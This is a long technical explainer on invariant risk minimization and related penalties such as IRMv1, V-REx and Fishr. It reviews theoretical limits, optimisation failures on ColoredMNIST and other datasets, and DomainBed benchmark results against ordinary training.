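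MRI has its own weakness, because it also constrains features whose relation to the label is stable. In the earlier three-variable regression, where X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect, E[fY] is (w₁ + 2w₂)σ². This is equal in the two environments only if w₁ = −2w₂, which makes the output uncorrelated with Y. The best predictor that meets this condition outputs zero for every input, even though X₁ alone would predict Y well. Huh and Baidya assume that every environment has the same label distribution, but the variance of Y doubles between environments in this example. MRI therefore suits ColoredMNIST better than a group of hospitals with different mixes of patients.

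### How many environments does IRM need?

The full definition excludes the non-invariant predictor in the two-input problem, but the learner can check whether a predictor meets it only in the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many training environments are necessary when the learner has unlimited data from each. In its model, every example has some invariant features and dₑ spurious ones, all normally distributed around means that depend on the label. The means and variances of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the spurious features vary. The input is a function of all these features, and they can be recovered from it.

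If that function is linear, the result depends on whether there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, dₑ. With more than dₑ environments, and barring degenerate cases, any linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero head ignores the spurious features. With dₑ or fewer environments whose spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so increasing λ cannot remove it.

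Suppose two staining features each have a variance of 1. In tumour patches their means are 1 and 3 at one hospital and 3 and 1 at another, and in normal patches the signs are reversed. At both hospitals, the sum of the two features has a mean of 4 in tumour patches and −4 in normal ones, with a variance of 2. If tumours are equally common at both, the average label for each value of the sum is the same too, so the sum meets the full definition of invariance across these two training hospitals, not just IRMv1's version. At a third hospital, where the means in tumour patches are −1 and −3, the sum's relation to the label reverses, so adding that hospital to the training data would rule the sum out.

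Arjovsky and colleagues had already shown that roughly d − r + d/r environments are enough for linear models, where d is the input dimension and r is the rank of the representation. For images, this can be close to the number of pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a much lower threshold, but they also show that fewer environments than that are not enough. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so their linear result would protect against at most two spurious dimensions, and differences in staining and scanners probably involve more than two.

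The non-invariant solution can be far from the invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint. If the classes aren't too unbalanced, this predictor has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor in any training environment where its combined spurious signal is strong enough relative to the noise. In their toy examples, such predictors usually continued to exist until the number of environments approached the number of spurious dimensions minus the number of invariant ones.

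### Nearly invariant in training, ERM elsewhere

For non-linear representations, a small penalty does not guarantee invariance, even with many training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a counterexample in which each label in each training environment has a ball around its mean in the space of spurious features, large enough to contain almost all the corresponding examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls, but outside them it also outputs the spurious features, which the head uses as ERM would.

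If each spurious feature has a variance of 1, the share of training inputs outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. For 200 spurious dimensions and ε = 2, p is about 10⁻¹¹. The predictor is identical to the best invariant one on all other training inputs, and its IRM penalty is of order p². Using ERM on the few inputs outside the balls lowers the ordinary risk in proportion to their share, whereas the penalty grows with the square of that share. Even a λ of 100,000 would probably not make the penalty outweigh the gain in this example.

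The predictor behaves very differently in a new environment. A typical example lies about √dₑ from the mean of its own environment. If the mean of a new environment is a few times √dₑ away from every training mean, almost all of its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as the ERM predictor. If the spurious correlations there are also strongly reversed, the error rate is above 97.5% minus a small correction. This bound assumes that the training environments are similar enough for one pooled classifier to predict reasonably well in each.

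Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case, because ERM already does well in new environments that resemble the training ones. They extend the result to penalties on the variance of the risks, since their predictor has almost the same risk as the invariant predictor in each training environment. However, they prove only that such a predictor exists and that the training objective can favour it. A real network may not tend to learn a rule that switches abruptly at the edge of the training data. The construction therefore shows only that constraining a flexible network on familiar inputs does not determine how it behaves elsewhere.

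#### Rescaling the penalty

*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) explains why the penalty in this construction is so small. For squared error, the gradient penalty is proportional to ‖G(w − w\*)‖², where w\* is the best head for the environment and G = E[ΦΦᵀ] is the Gram matrix of the features. If a feature is almost always zero, its entries in G are tiny, so a large error in its weight adds almost nothing to the penalty.

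Suppose a spurious feature is ±1 on one input in a million and zero on the rest, and the head's weight on it is wrong by 1. Its contribution to ‖G(w − w\*)‖² is 10⁻¹², although the error raises the squared-error risk by 10⁻⁶. Khezeli and colleagues therefore propose IRMv2, which penalises the excess risk itself:

‖G^(1/2)(w − w\*)‖² = (risk with the shared head) − (risk with the environment's own best head).

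In the construction with the balls, this penalty should shrink in proportion to p instead of p², so a large enough λ could outweigh ERM's gain. The penalty would still be far too small to detect in a realistic sample. For linear representations and squared error, Khezeli and colleagues prove that IRM recovers an invariant predictor, but only when there are more training environments than spurious dimensions, which is the same threshold as before.

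Excess risk has a drawback too, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the features. In the three-variable regression with the head (1, 0), it is 9.1 in the first environment for every non-zero scaling of the effect X₂ and drops to zero only when the scaling is exactly zero. Gradually shrinking the spurious feature therefore doesn't reduce the excess risk, whereas it smoothly reduces the IRMv1 penalty. In experiments on small synthetic problems, Khezeli and colleagues found that IRMv2 succeeded on a classification task modelled on the cows and camels, where the other methods scored close to chance, but failed on another classification task where IRMv1 succeeded.

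### Unequal noise and REx

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that unequal label noise can make an invariant predictor's risk differ between environments. This is why V-REx favoured a predictor based on the effect over one based on the cause in the three-variable regression.

In classification, the same problem can arise when some environments contain more hard cases. Suppose the tissue in a patch is either clear, in which case it determines the label, or ambiguous, in which case the patch is a tumour half the time. If 10% of patches are ambiguous at one hospital and 30% at another, the best invariant predictor has error rates of 5% and 15%. V-REx penalises the difference in risk even though the relation between tissue and label is the same at both hospitals.

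Suppose the patches also contain a staining cue that, on ambiguous tissue, is no better than chance at the first hospital but correct five-sixths of the time at the second. A model that follows this cue whenever the tissue is ambiguous has an error rate of 5% at both hospitals. Its risks are equal and its average risk is lower than that of a model that uses only the tissue, so V-REx prefers it at every λ. Yet the cue is spurious by the definition of invariance, because its relation to the label differs between the hospitals. The hospitals also differ in their mix of inputs, and Krueger and colleagues present the handling of such shifts as an advantage of REx over IRM. Equalising risks is useful when it protects against a worse mix of inputs, but not when the model does it by relying on a spurious cue.

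Fishr has a similar weakness, because matching the gradient variances for the head's bias is close to matching the risks. IRM avoids the problem only if the noise leaves the average label unchanged, as zero-mean additive noise does in regression. If annotators mislabel 10% of patches at one hospital and 20% at another, the average label for a clear tumour is 0.9 at the first and 0.8 at the second. Tumour shape then no longer meets the definition of invariance, so even an exact implementation of IRM would reject it.

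### When the network fits every training example

A large network can interpolate a finite training set, meaning that it fits every example perfectly, including the mislabelled ones. As the network becomes more confident in the given labels, the IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr penalties all approach zero, whatever features it uses. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties did so in the long ERM run described earlier.

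For a binary classifier with cross-entropy loss, let an example's margin m be the network's raw output multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the label. The example contributes m/(1 + eᵐ) to the size of the IRMv1 derivative, which is 0.27 at m = 1 but 0.0005 at m = 10. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by scaling up the outputs of any rule that fits the training data.

A training loss near zero is enough to make the penalty small. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proves that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how quickly the risk's derivative changes with the dummy multiplier. The penalty is therefore also low when the training environments are so similar that spurious features give a low loss in all of them.

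#### Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty

The same work proposes a repair that applies REx's extrapolation to the IRMv1 penalty. A weighted sum of the original penalties would not give the penalty in a more extreme environment, because each one averages the gradient and then squares it. The repair squares the derivative for each example first and then averages:

Jₑ = E[(derivative of the example's loss with respect to the dummy multiplier)²].

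Jₑ is linear in the data distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. One version of the method combines the Jₑ as minimax REx combines the risks. The other adds the variance of the Jₑ to their sum, as in V-REx. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy and calibration over existing IRM variants in experiments on synthetic data and four image datasets.

The change also has drawbacks. On ColoredMNIST, using the squared-error calculation from earlier, the shape rule has an IRMv1 penalty of zero but a Jₑ of 0.19 in both environments, because individual labels are noisy. The colour rule has Jₑ values of 0.32 and 0.18, so Jₑ still favours shape on average. But a network that outputs zero for every input has a Jₑ of zero, and a large λ pushes the outputs towards zero. The method also doesn't help when the network fits every example perfectly. Every example's gradient is then zero,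 which makes every Jₑ and any weighted combination of them zero too. Extrapolation can help only while the network still makes errors that differ between environments.

#### When interpolation rules out invariance

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that, in some problems, no learning method that fits its training data perfectly can find an invariant classifier, whatever penalty it uses. Models that fit this well often still do well on new data from the same distribution, which is known as "benign overfitting".

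In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is a vector of d numbers,

x = y·(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise.

The direction μ_c carries the invariant signal, and the perpendicular direction μ_s carries the spurious one. θ lies between −1 and 1 and differs between environments. A classifier's robust error is its error rate at the worst possible θ. There are two training environments, each with more than 65 examples, and θ is 1 in one of them.

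Wald and colleagues study classifiers trained on a total of N examples. They show that for any required margin γ up to 1/(4√N), there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d larger than N for which three results each hold with a probability of at least 99%. First, averaging the examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that separates the training data. Second, any learned linear classifier that separates the training data with margin γ has a robust error of at least 50%. Third, a two-stage algorithm that does not interpolate can bring the robust error below any chosen target.

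The theorem holds even when good interpolating classifiers exist. When the target error is small enough, μ_c itself very probably separates the training data, but no method can reliably distinguish it from other separating directions in such a high-dimensional space. The proof first shows that any part of a classifier that isn't a combination of the training inputs has almost no effect on new predictions. It then shows that separating the data with a margin requires a certain total weight on the examples from the environment with θ = 1. Each of those examples contains μ_s, so the classifier gets a large spurious component.

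The theorem covers linear classifiers when the spurious signal is sufficiently stronger than the invariant one and the second environment's θ is not far below zero. With equal sample sizes and the largest allowed margin, that θ must be above about −0.01, so the theorem does not cover a balanced pair of environments with clearly opposite correlations. It covers every value of θ only if one environment has more than about 4,600 times as many examples as the other. Wald and colleagues nevertheless expect methods that fail in such a simple setting to fail in more complicated ones.

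They also give a reason to expect the theorem to apply to IRMv1. For linearly separable data and losses such as cross-entropy, they add a small penalty on the size of the weights to the IRMv1 objective. As this weight penalty goes to zero, the direction of the best classifier approaches the direction with the largest margin. The IRMv1 term therefore doesn't keep the solution from separating the data.

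#### The two-stage algorithm

The algorithm of Wald and colleagues enforces invariance only after reducing each input to two numbers. It works as follows:

1. Split each environment's data in half. On the first half, fit a separate linear classifier for each environment by averaging the inputs multiplied by their labels.
2. On the second half, use the outputs of these two classifiers as features, and choose one weight for each. The weights must give positive examples the same average output in both environments, and among the weights that do so, the algorithm picks those that best fit the labels.

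Apart from noise, the classifier for environment e points in the direction μ_c + θₑμ_s. If θ is 1 in one environment and ½ in the other, weighting their classifiers by −½ and 1 respectively cancels μ_s and leaves ½μ_c. Each first-stage classifier can interpolate its own data, but the second stage has only two weights, too few to memorise the held-out examples. θ must still differ between the environments, because otherwise any weights that cancel μ_s also cancel μ_c.

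In simulations, Wald and colleagues used 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. For small d, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had much higher robust accuracy than ERM. Once d grew well beyond 100, all five methods fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy fell to about that of ERM, with IRMv1 almost indistinguishable from ERM. The two-stage algorithm, with a V-REx penalty in the second stage, did not fit the training data perfectly and remained robust.

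Wald and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. They trained linear classifiers on d random features from a fixed, pretrained network and penalised differences in the rate of missed positives between the two backgrounds. With a single classifier, the penalty reduced this difference for small d but had no effect once d reached about 1,000 and the classifier interpolated the training data. In a version of the two-stage algorithm that used all the training data in both stages, the penalty reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of d. The pretrained network was fixed in both cases, so fixing the representation was not enough on its own to keep the penalty effective.

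## Can a penalty keep a correct representation correct during training?

Zhang and colleagues examined this question in two experiments on ColoredMNIST. In the first, they varied how long a network trained with ERM before the penalty started. In the second, they started the network from the correct solution and checked whether training with a penalty preserved it.

### Random starts and ERM pretraining

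The first experiment compared nine methods, six of which compare environments: IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, IGA, Fish and CLOvE. Of the other three, spectral decoupling (SD) penalises large outputs, RSC masks the features with the largest gradients so that the last layer must use others, and LfF gives more weight to examples that an easily learned feature predicts incorrectly.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 390 units, using ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs before applying each method. They tried five penalty weights per method, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 for IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr, IGA and CLOvE. They chose the weight and the stopping epoch by test accuracy, so each method's result is the best one found in the search.

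From random initial weights, all nine methods failed at all five penalty weights. The table shows test accuracy for six of them. For comparison, ERM alone scored 27.3%, and a network trained on images without colour scored 72.1%.

| Method | No pretraining (%) | Best of 50 to 250 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 54.0 | 68.9 |
| V-REx | 53.1 | 69.3 |
| Fishr | 53.9 | 69.2 |
| SD | 49.8 | 65.5 |
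| CLOvE | 43.9 | 63.7 |
| IGA | 51.8 | 50.7 |

Pretraining helped every method in the table except IGA. But accuracy did not vary consistently with the length of pretraining, and too much pretraining could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. Even at the best length, every method was less accurate than the network trained without colour.

Zhang and colleagues argue that random starts fail because the penalties are already low when a network's outputs are close to zero. They show this by plotting the penalties for the two-input problem described earlier, with X₁ wrong 10% of the time in both training environments and X₂ wrong 10% and 30% of the time. For a predictor that uses only the invariant input X₁, with weight w, the IRMv1 penalty is (w² − 0.8w)². This is zero at w = 0.8, the invariant solution, and at w = 0, where the predictor ignores its input. Moving from 0 to 0.8 lowers the training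 loss by 0.32, but at λ = 1,000 the weighted penalty rises to 25.6 on the way. Gradient descent from a start near zero therefore stops at about w = 0.0006. Using X₂ as well does not help, because the penalty rises in every direction from zero.

ERM pretraining gets the network past this barrier while the penalty is off, but it leads to the ERM solution. Here that solution has weights of 0.67 on X₁ and 0.28 on X₂, which is closer to IRMv1's false solution at (0.625, 0.331) than to the invariant one at (0.8, 0). Zhang and colleagues found that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often leads uphill.

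They also found long, narrow ravines in the loss, which slow gradient methods. V-REx produces such a ravine on ColoredMNIST. With the same ±1 coding and squared error as in the earlier calculations, let the predictor be w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour. The correct solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0. At λ = 100,000, the loss around this point curves about 1,100 times as steeply in the colour direction as in the shape direction. Plain gradient descent needs steps small enough for the steep direction, so it adjusts the weight on shape very slowly.

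### Starting from the correct solution

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ColoredMNIST without the colour, so that it learned only shape. They then continued training on the coloured images, using the largest penalty weight from their search, which was 100,000 for most methods and 1,000 for SD. They left out Fish, which failed to learn the task, and RSC and LfF, whose accuracy fell too fast. With each of the other six methods, test accuracy moved away from its correct starting point during training. They conclude that the training loss pulls the network towards colour, which predicts the training labels better than shape does.

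They offer two possible explanations. The penalty may have false solutions, which satisfy it while still using colour, or it may be too weak to keep the representation correct against the training loss. From this and the results with random starts, they mainly conclude that the same penalties are too strong for reliable optimisation and too weak to enforce the intended constraint.

The results for SD are weak evidence about invariance, because SD never compares environments. It also penalises large outputs, which by itself moves the network away from the correct weights. The evidence for the other five methods comes from one small, fully connected network trained on one artificial task, in which the spurious cue is the stronger one in both training environments. It also covers a finite range of penalty weights, so a larger weight might have held the network in place. Test accuracy is an indirect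 measure too, since it can fall when a network memorises randomly flipped labels, even if the network still ignores colour. Testing on grey digits, as Ramé and colleagues did, would help to distinguish memorisation from reliance on colour.

### Why drift is expected

Let x measure how much a network relies on colour, with x = 0 at the correct solution. Colour helps in training, so the training loss falls at some rate g as x rises from zero. A smooth penalty with its minimum at x = 0 has zero slope there, so at first it does not oppose the increase in x, however large its weight λ is. In V-REx, for example, the penalty has no gradient when the risks are equal across training environments, so the first update is exactly an ERM update.

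The penalty opposes the drift only once x is above zero, and the drift stops where the penalty's slope equals g. A quadratic penalty, λx²/2, has slope λx, so the drift stops at x = g/λ. A quartic penalty, λx⁴/4, has slope λx³, so the drift stops at x = (g/λ)^(1/3). If g/λ is 0.001, x settles at 0.001 under the quadratic penalty and 0.1 under the quartic one. Reducing that 0.1 to 0.01 would take a λ 1,000 times larger.

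Fishr can behave like the quartic penalty. If the head's weight on a colour feature stays fixed while the network scales the feature by x, the gradient for that weight grows roughly in proportion to x. The variance of that gradient then grows as x², and the squared difference between the environments' variances, which Fishr penalises, grows as x⁴.

For V-REx on ColoredMNIST, the penalty is quadratic in the colour weight w₂. At the correct solution the pull is g = 0.525, and the network settles at about

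w₂ = 0.525 / (1 + 0.01125λ).

The shift is 0.04 at λ = 1,000 and 0.0005 at λ = 100,000, compared with 0.6 under ERM. For IRMv1 at λ = 100,000, it is about 0.001. Shifts this small would barely affect test accuracy, so a penalty that is weak in this sense does not explain the drift that Zhang and colleagues saw with V-REx and IRMv1.

But the calculation has only two weights, while their network had about 306,000. With two environments, V-REx compares only two risks, and a large network can change in many ways that leave them equal. Suppose the network starts to follow colour, which is wrong for 20% of the images in the first environment and 10% in the second, and also memorises half of the images that colour gets wrong in the first. Its error rate is then 10% in both. If the risks are error rates, the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ, so it cannot counteract the change. This favours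 the explanation by false solutions, at least for V-REx, though the false solution here involves memorisation as well as colour.

### Gradual shrinkage or removal at a threshold

In the preprint *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyse how reliance on a spurious feature changes as λ grows. They borrow from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation when heated. Near the transition the magnetisation is small, so the first few terms of an expansion in powers of the magnetisation determine what happens. They expand the training objective in the same way around zero reliance.

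In their basic model, a single spurious feature X passes through two weights, w in the representation and θ in the head. The network's reliance on the feature, which they call its loading, is the product β = wθ. The objective, apart from a constant, is

−a·wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ)·w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ)·w² + ½μ·θ².

Here a is the average of XY, which measures how well the feature predicts the label, and m is the curvature of the training loss. μ is the strength of weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, and γ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment. λ₂ multiplies a penalty quadratic in the network's weights, and λ₄ multiplies a quartic one.

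To find where training settles, write A = μ + λ₂γ and B = m + λ₄γ. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and θ to zero gives Aw = θ(a − Bβ) and μθ = w(a − Bβ). Multiplying these equations and dividing by wθ gives (a − Bβ)² = Aμ. For positive a, the loading is therefore

β = [a − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))] / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative.

When a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the loading is 0.4 without a penalty. The quartic penalty reduces it to 0.04 at λ₄ = 9 and 0.004 at λ₄ = 99, and the loading keeps shrinking as λ₄ grows but never reaches zero. The quadratic penalty reduces it to 0.2 at λ₂ = 0.8, to 0.1 at λ₂ = 1.5, and to exactly zero at λ₂ = 2.4 and above.

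A strong enough quadratic penalty can prevent reliance here, although it always left some in the calculation above. Here the training loss pulls on w with a force proportional to θ, and on θ with a force proportional to w, so there is no pull when both weights are zero. A strong enough quadratic penalty then makes any small disturbance die out. The quartic penalty is negligible close to zero, so a disturbance grows at first at the same rate for every λ₄, and the penalty only determines where it stops.

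The threshold also depends on the weight decay, μ. It equals (a²/μ − μ)/γ, which rises from 2.4 to about 25 if μ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Without weight decay there is no threshold, because the network can make w very small and θ very large, which brings the penalty close to zero without changing the predictions. IRMv1 prevents a similar rescaling by fixing the head.

#### Which methods remove a spurious feature?

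Wang and colleagues expand a range of published penalties around zero reliance. The table gives their predictions for the most relevant methods. Mean matching, which they call MMD-mean, penalises differences between the environments' average features.

| Method | Main term near zero, in the weights | Predicted effect as the penalty grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matching | Quadratic | Removes the feature at a threshold |
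| IGA | Quadratic, with higher-order corrections | Removes the feature at a threshold |
| V-REx, Fishr | Quartic | Shrink reliance gradually, with some left at any finite strength |
| IRMv1 | Quartic, then a negative sixth-order and a positive eighth-order term | Reliance may rise and fall, with sudden drops at large strengths |
| Worst-environment training (group DRO) | Reweights the training loss | Reliance falls, but can level off above zero |
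| Fish | Quadratic and quartic, of either sign | May suppress the feature at first, then becomes unstable |

Each environment's risk contains the term −cₑβ, where cₑ is the average of XY in environment e. The V-REx penalty, which is the variance of these risks, therefore contains Var(cₑ)β². Because β is a product of two weights, this term is quartic in those weights. In IRMv1, the coefficient of β² is instead the average of cₑ², which is positive for every predictive feature, even a perfectly stable one. IRMv1 therefore suppresses both stable and spurious features close to zero, which is consistent with its failure from random starts.

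Removal at a threshold does not always help. Mean matching, like the feature matching discussed earlier, ignores a feature's relation to the label, so on ColoredMNIST γ is zero for colour and the method never removes it. IGA does target that relation. If cₑ has variance V across environments, IGA's threshold in the basic model is λ = (a − μ)/(2V), which is 20 for the values above with V = 0.01. A feature with a constant cₑ is unaffected. Yet IGA was the only method in the table of Zhang and colleagues' results that gained nothing from pretraining. Wang and colleagues' theory describes where training settles, but does not establish whether a network reaches that point.

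The result for V-REx assumes that the risks are equal across environments when the network ignores the spurious feature. Otherwise the penalty contains another term, −2λ·Cov(Lₑ, cₑ)·β, where Lₑ is the risk without the feature. Suppose Lₑ is 0.3 and 0.4 in two environments and cₑ is 0.2 and 0.5. The covariance is 0.0075, so at λ = 1,000 this term contributes a gradient of 15 towards the spurious feature, compared with 0.35 from the training loss. The correct solution is then not a minimum of the penalty, and V-REx itself drives the network away from it. The same problem occurs in the earlier example, where a staining cue equalised the error rates of two hospitals.

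#### What is exact, and what the experiments add

The threshold and loading formulas are exact only for the basic model, with one feature, two multiplied weights, squared error and the explicit quadratic and quartic terms. For other smooth losses and penalties, the curvature at zero still gives the exact point where zero reliance becomes stable or unstable, but the formula for the remaining loading holds only approximately, near that point. For standard networks with ReLU units, the theory applies only between the kinks. Wang and colleagues also stress that the true sensitivity of each feature cannot be determined from a finite set of training environments alone.

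They tested the predictions on synthetic data with four environments, one stable feature, one spurious feature and four noise features. The patterns in the table also appeared in ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers, though at different penalty strengths. Mean matching damaged the stable feature earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because chance differences between the smaller samples made the feature's average seem to vary.

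Another test used MNIST digits with the same two label groups and 25% label noise as ColoredMNIST. The spurious cue was a bright marker in a corner of the image. Its correlation with the label was about 0.7 in training, varying slightly between the four environments, and −0.7 at test. In one setting, all four environments contained the same digit images and the same flipped labels, and only the markers differed. In the other, each environment had its own images, matched for digit and coarse appearance.

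The table reports three measures. Marker response is how much the network's output changes when the marker appears, relative to a network without a penalty. Digit AUC is the probability that the network ranks a digit from 0 to 4 above one from 5 to 9, with the effect of the marker averaged out. Test AUC measures ranking in the same way, but against the noisy labels in the test environments. Chance gives a test AUC of 0.5, and a perfect digit classifier would reach 0.75.

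| Setting | Method and strength | Marker response | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| | Fishr, 30 million | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| | Mean matching, 1 million | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Different digits | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| | Fishr, 1 million | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
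| | Fishr, 10 million | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment had the same digits, V-REx and Fishr almost eliminated the networks' reliance on the marker and preserved their use of the digits. The reliance that remains at any finite penalty strength is therefore not a serious practical problem in itself. These networks started from random weights without ERM pretraining, so the failures that Zhang and colleagues saw from random starts are not universal.

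The same-digit setting strongly favours the penalties, however, because each training step used the same digits in all four environments, so any difference in loss came from the markers. Real environments, such as hospitals, never contain identical patients. When the digits differed between environments, the penalties suppressed the marker only by also damaging what the network had learned about digits. V-REx cut the marker response to 9%, but its test AUC was only 0.545, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smaller differences between the network's scores for different digits. Fishr at 10 million removed nearly all of the marker response but also lost some accuracy on digits. The different-digit setting had only a quarter as many training images per environment, so sample size may account for part of the gap.

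### Can better optimisation solve the problem?

One reply to these results is that the penalties are sound but the usual way of minimising them is poor. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied gradient directions during training on VLCS, a collection of photographs from several sources. Under Fishr, gradients from different environments were poorly aligned early in training, between steps 500 and 5,000, and later became similar to those under ERM. Do and colleagues see this as a weakness that slows Fishr down at the start.

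Their method, POGM, takes the matching of gradients out of the loss function:

1. Copy the current model once for each environment and train each copy briefly on that environment's data.
2. Record how far and in which direction each copy has moved, and average these movements. The average approximates an ERM update.
3. Find the weighted mix of the movements that agrees least with the average, and add a step in that direction to the ERM update. A parameter κ limits its size, and κ = 0 gives plain ERM.

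This needs no second derivatives. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite of seven image datasets, POGM averaged 71.7% accuracy, against 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for ERM. On VLCS the figures were 82.0%, 78.2% and 77.6%, but on ColoredMNIST POGM scored 66.3% and Fishr 68.8%. All these results used data from the test environment to select models. In one of Do and colleagues' comparisons, POGM's accuracy on ColoredMNIST dropped from 64.7% to 51.4% when they selected models using only the training environments.

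POGM also could not hold a correct solution on ColoredMNIST, because its update rule never gives a training environment a negative weight. At the shape-only solution, both training environments pull towards colour, with forces of 0.45 and 0.6 in the squared-error example, so any mix with non-negative weights does too. Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast between V-REx and training on the worst environment. V-REx can give an environment a negative weight, but only once the risks differ.

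Chen, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) that the training loss and the penalty in IRMv1 conflict, so its results depend on careful tuning of the penalty weight λ. They describe the possible compromises as a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. Minimising a weighted sum of the two objectives cannot reach every point on this front. Suppose three models have a training loss and a penalty of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). All three are on the front, but no λ gives the middle one the lowest weighted sum, because λ would have to be both above 1.5 and below 0.67.

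A model with zero penalty is at the end of the front, where a large λ can still reach it, unless another model with zero penalty has a lower training loss. IRMv1's false solution in the earlier two-input problem is such a model, so the invariant solution is not on the front there, and no trade-off between the two objectives will select it. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* identifies losing the desired solution in this way as a general risk when a practical penalty replaces the original constraint.

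The remedy, called PAIR, optimises several OOD objectives together so that one can make up for the gaps in another. It then seeks a point on the front that suitably balances these objectives and the training loss. In the two-input problem, the false solution's risks in the two training environments differ by 0.017, while the invariant solution's risks are equal, so adding the V-REx penalty as a third objective puts the invariant solution back on the front. Adding V-REx could do harm, though, if the environments have unequal noise. In experiments on WILDS, Chen and colleagues report that PAIR reduced the compromises in optimisation and gave top OOD performance.

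A multi-objective method could in principle prevent some of the drift from a correct starting representation. If it accepts only steps that make no objective worse, it will reject a step towards using colour that raises the penalty even slightly. A weighted sum accepts that step if the training loss falls by more than the weighted penalty rises. But neither approach rejects steps that lower the training loss and leave every penalty unchanged, and a large network that can memorise its data has many such steps available. PAIR, the multi-objective method from *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, can also be hard to apply to a whole deep network. Its developers recommend on their code page that users pretrain the features with a separate algorithm, freeze them and use PAIR to tune only the last layer.

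## Do the penalties beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

Most comparisons between invariance penalties and ERM use DomainBed, a benchmark suite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built it because earlier studies used different datasets, networks and tuning rules, so their results were hard to compare. Two of its seven datasets are artificial, ColoredMNIST and RotatedMNIST, the latter with environments that show digits at different angles. The other five, VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, contain real images. PACS and OfficeHome each cover four image styles, TerraIncognita has camera-trap pictures of animals from four locations, and the larger DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles.

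For each dataset, DomainBed tests a method as follows:

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. Draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and λ, and train a network with each for the same number of steps.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a stated selection rule and record its accuracy in the held-out environment.
4. Do this for every environment in turn, average the results, and repeat the whole search three times.

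A dataset with four environments therefore takes 240 networks per method, and ERM gets the same budget as its competitors.

The rule for choosing among trained networks can change the result considerably. One option is to set aside 20% of the data from each training environment and choose the network with the highest average accuracy on that data. Another is to use validation data from the held-out environment, which gives the method information it would not have in practice.

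The penalties did poorly in early studies. According to Ramé and colleagues, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no existing method was significantly better than ERM when they controlled model selection and limited the hyperparameter search. Koh and colleagues likewise found no improvement from IRM on WILDS. Both studies date from 2020, before Fishr, which Ramé and colleagues designed partly in response to them.

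### Fishr's results on DomainBed

Fishr has the best DomainBed record of the three penalties. The table gives the accuracies that Ramé and colleagues reported in 2022, using test data to select models. It includes CORAL, an older method that penalises differences between the environments' feature covariances and ignores the labels.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
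| ColoredMNIST | 57.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 58.6 | 68.8 |
| RotatedMNIST | 97.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Average | 68.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Average without ColoredMNIST | 70.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

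Fishr had the highest average of the 18 methods compared, and only Fishr beat ERM on all five real datasets. If Fishr and ERM were equally good, Fishr would win on all five only about once in 32 tries, so this is some evidence of a real gain. Fishr also did well on both kinds of shift that Ramé and colleagues distinguish. ColoredMNIST has a correlation shift, where a cue's relation to the label changes, while the real datasets mostly have diversity shifts, where the images look different.

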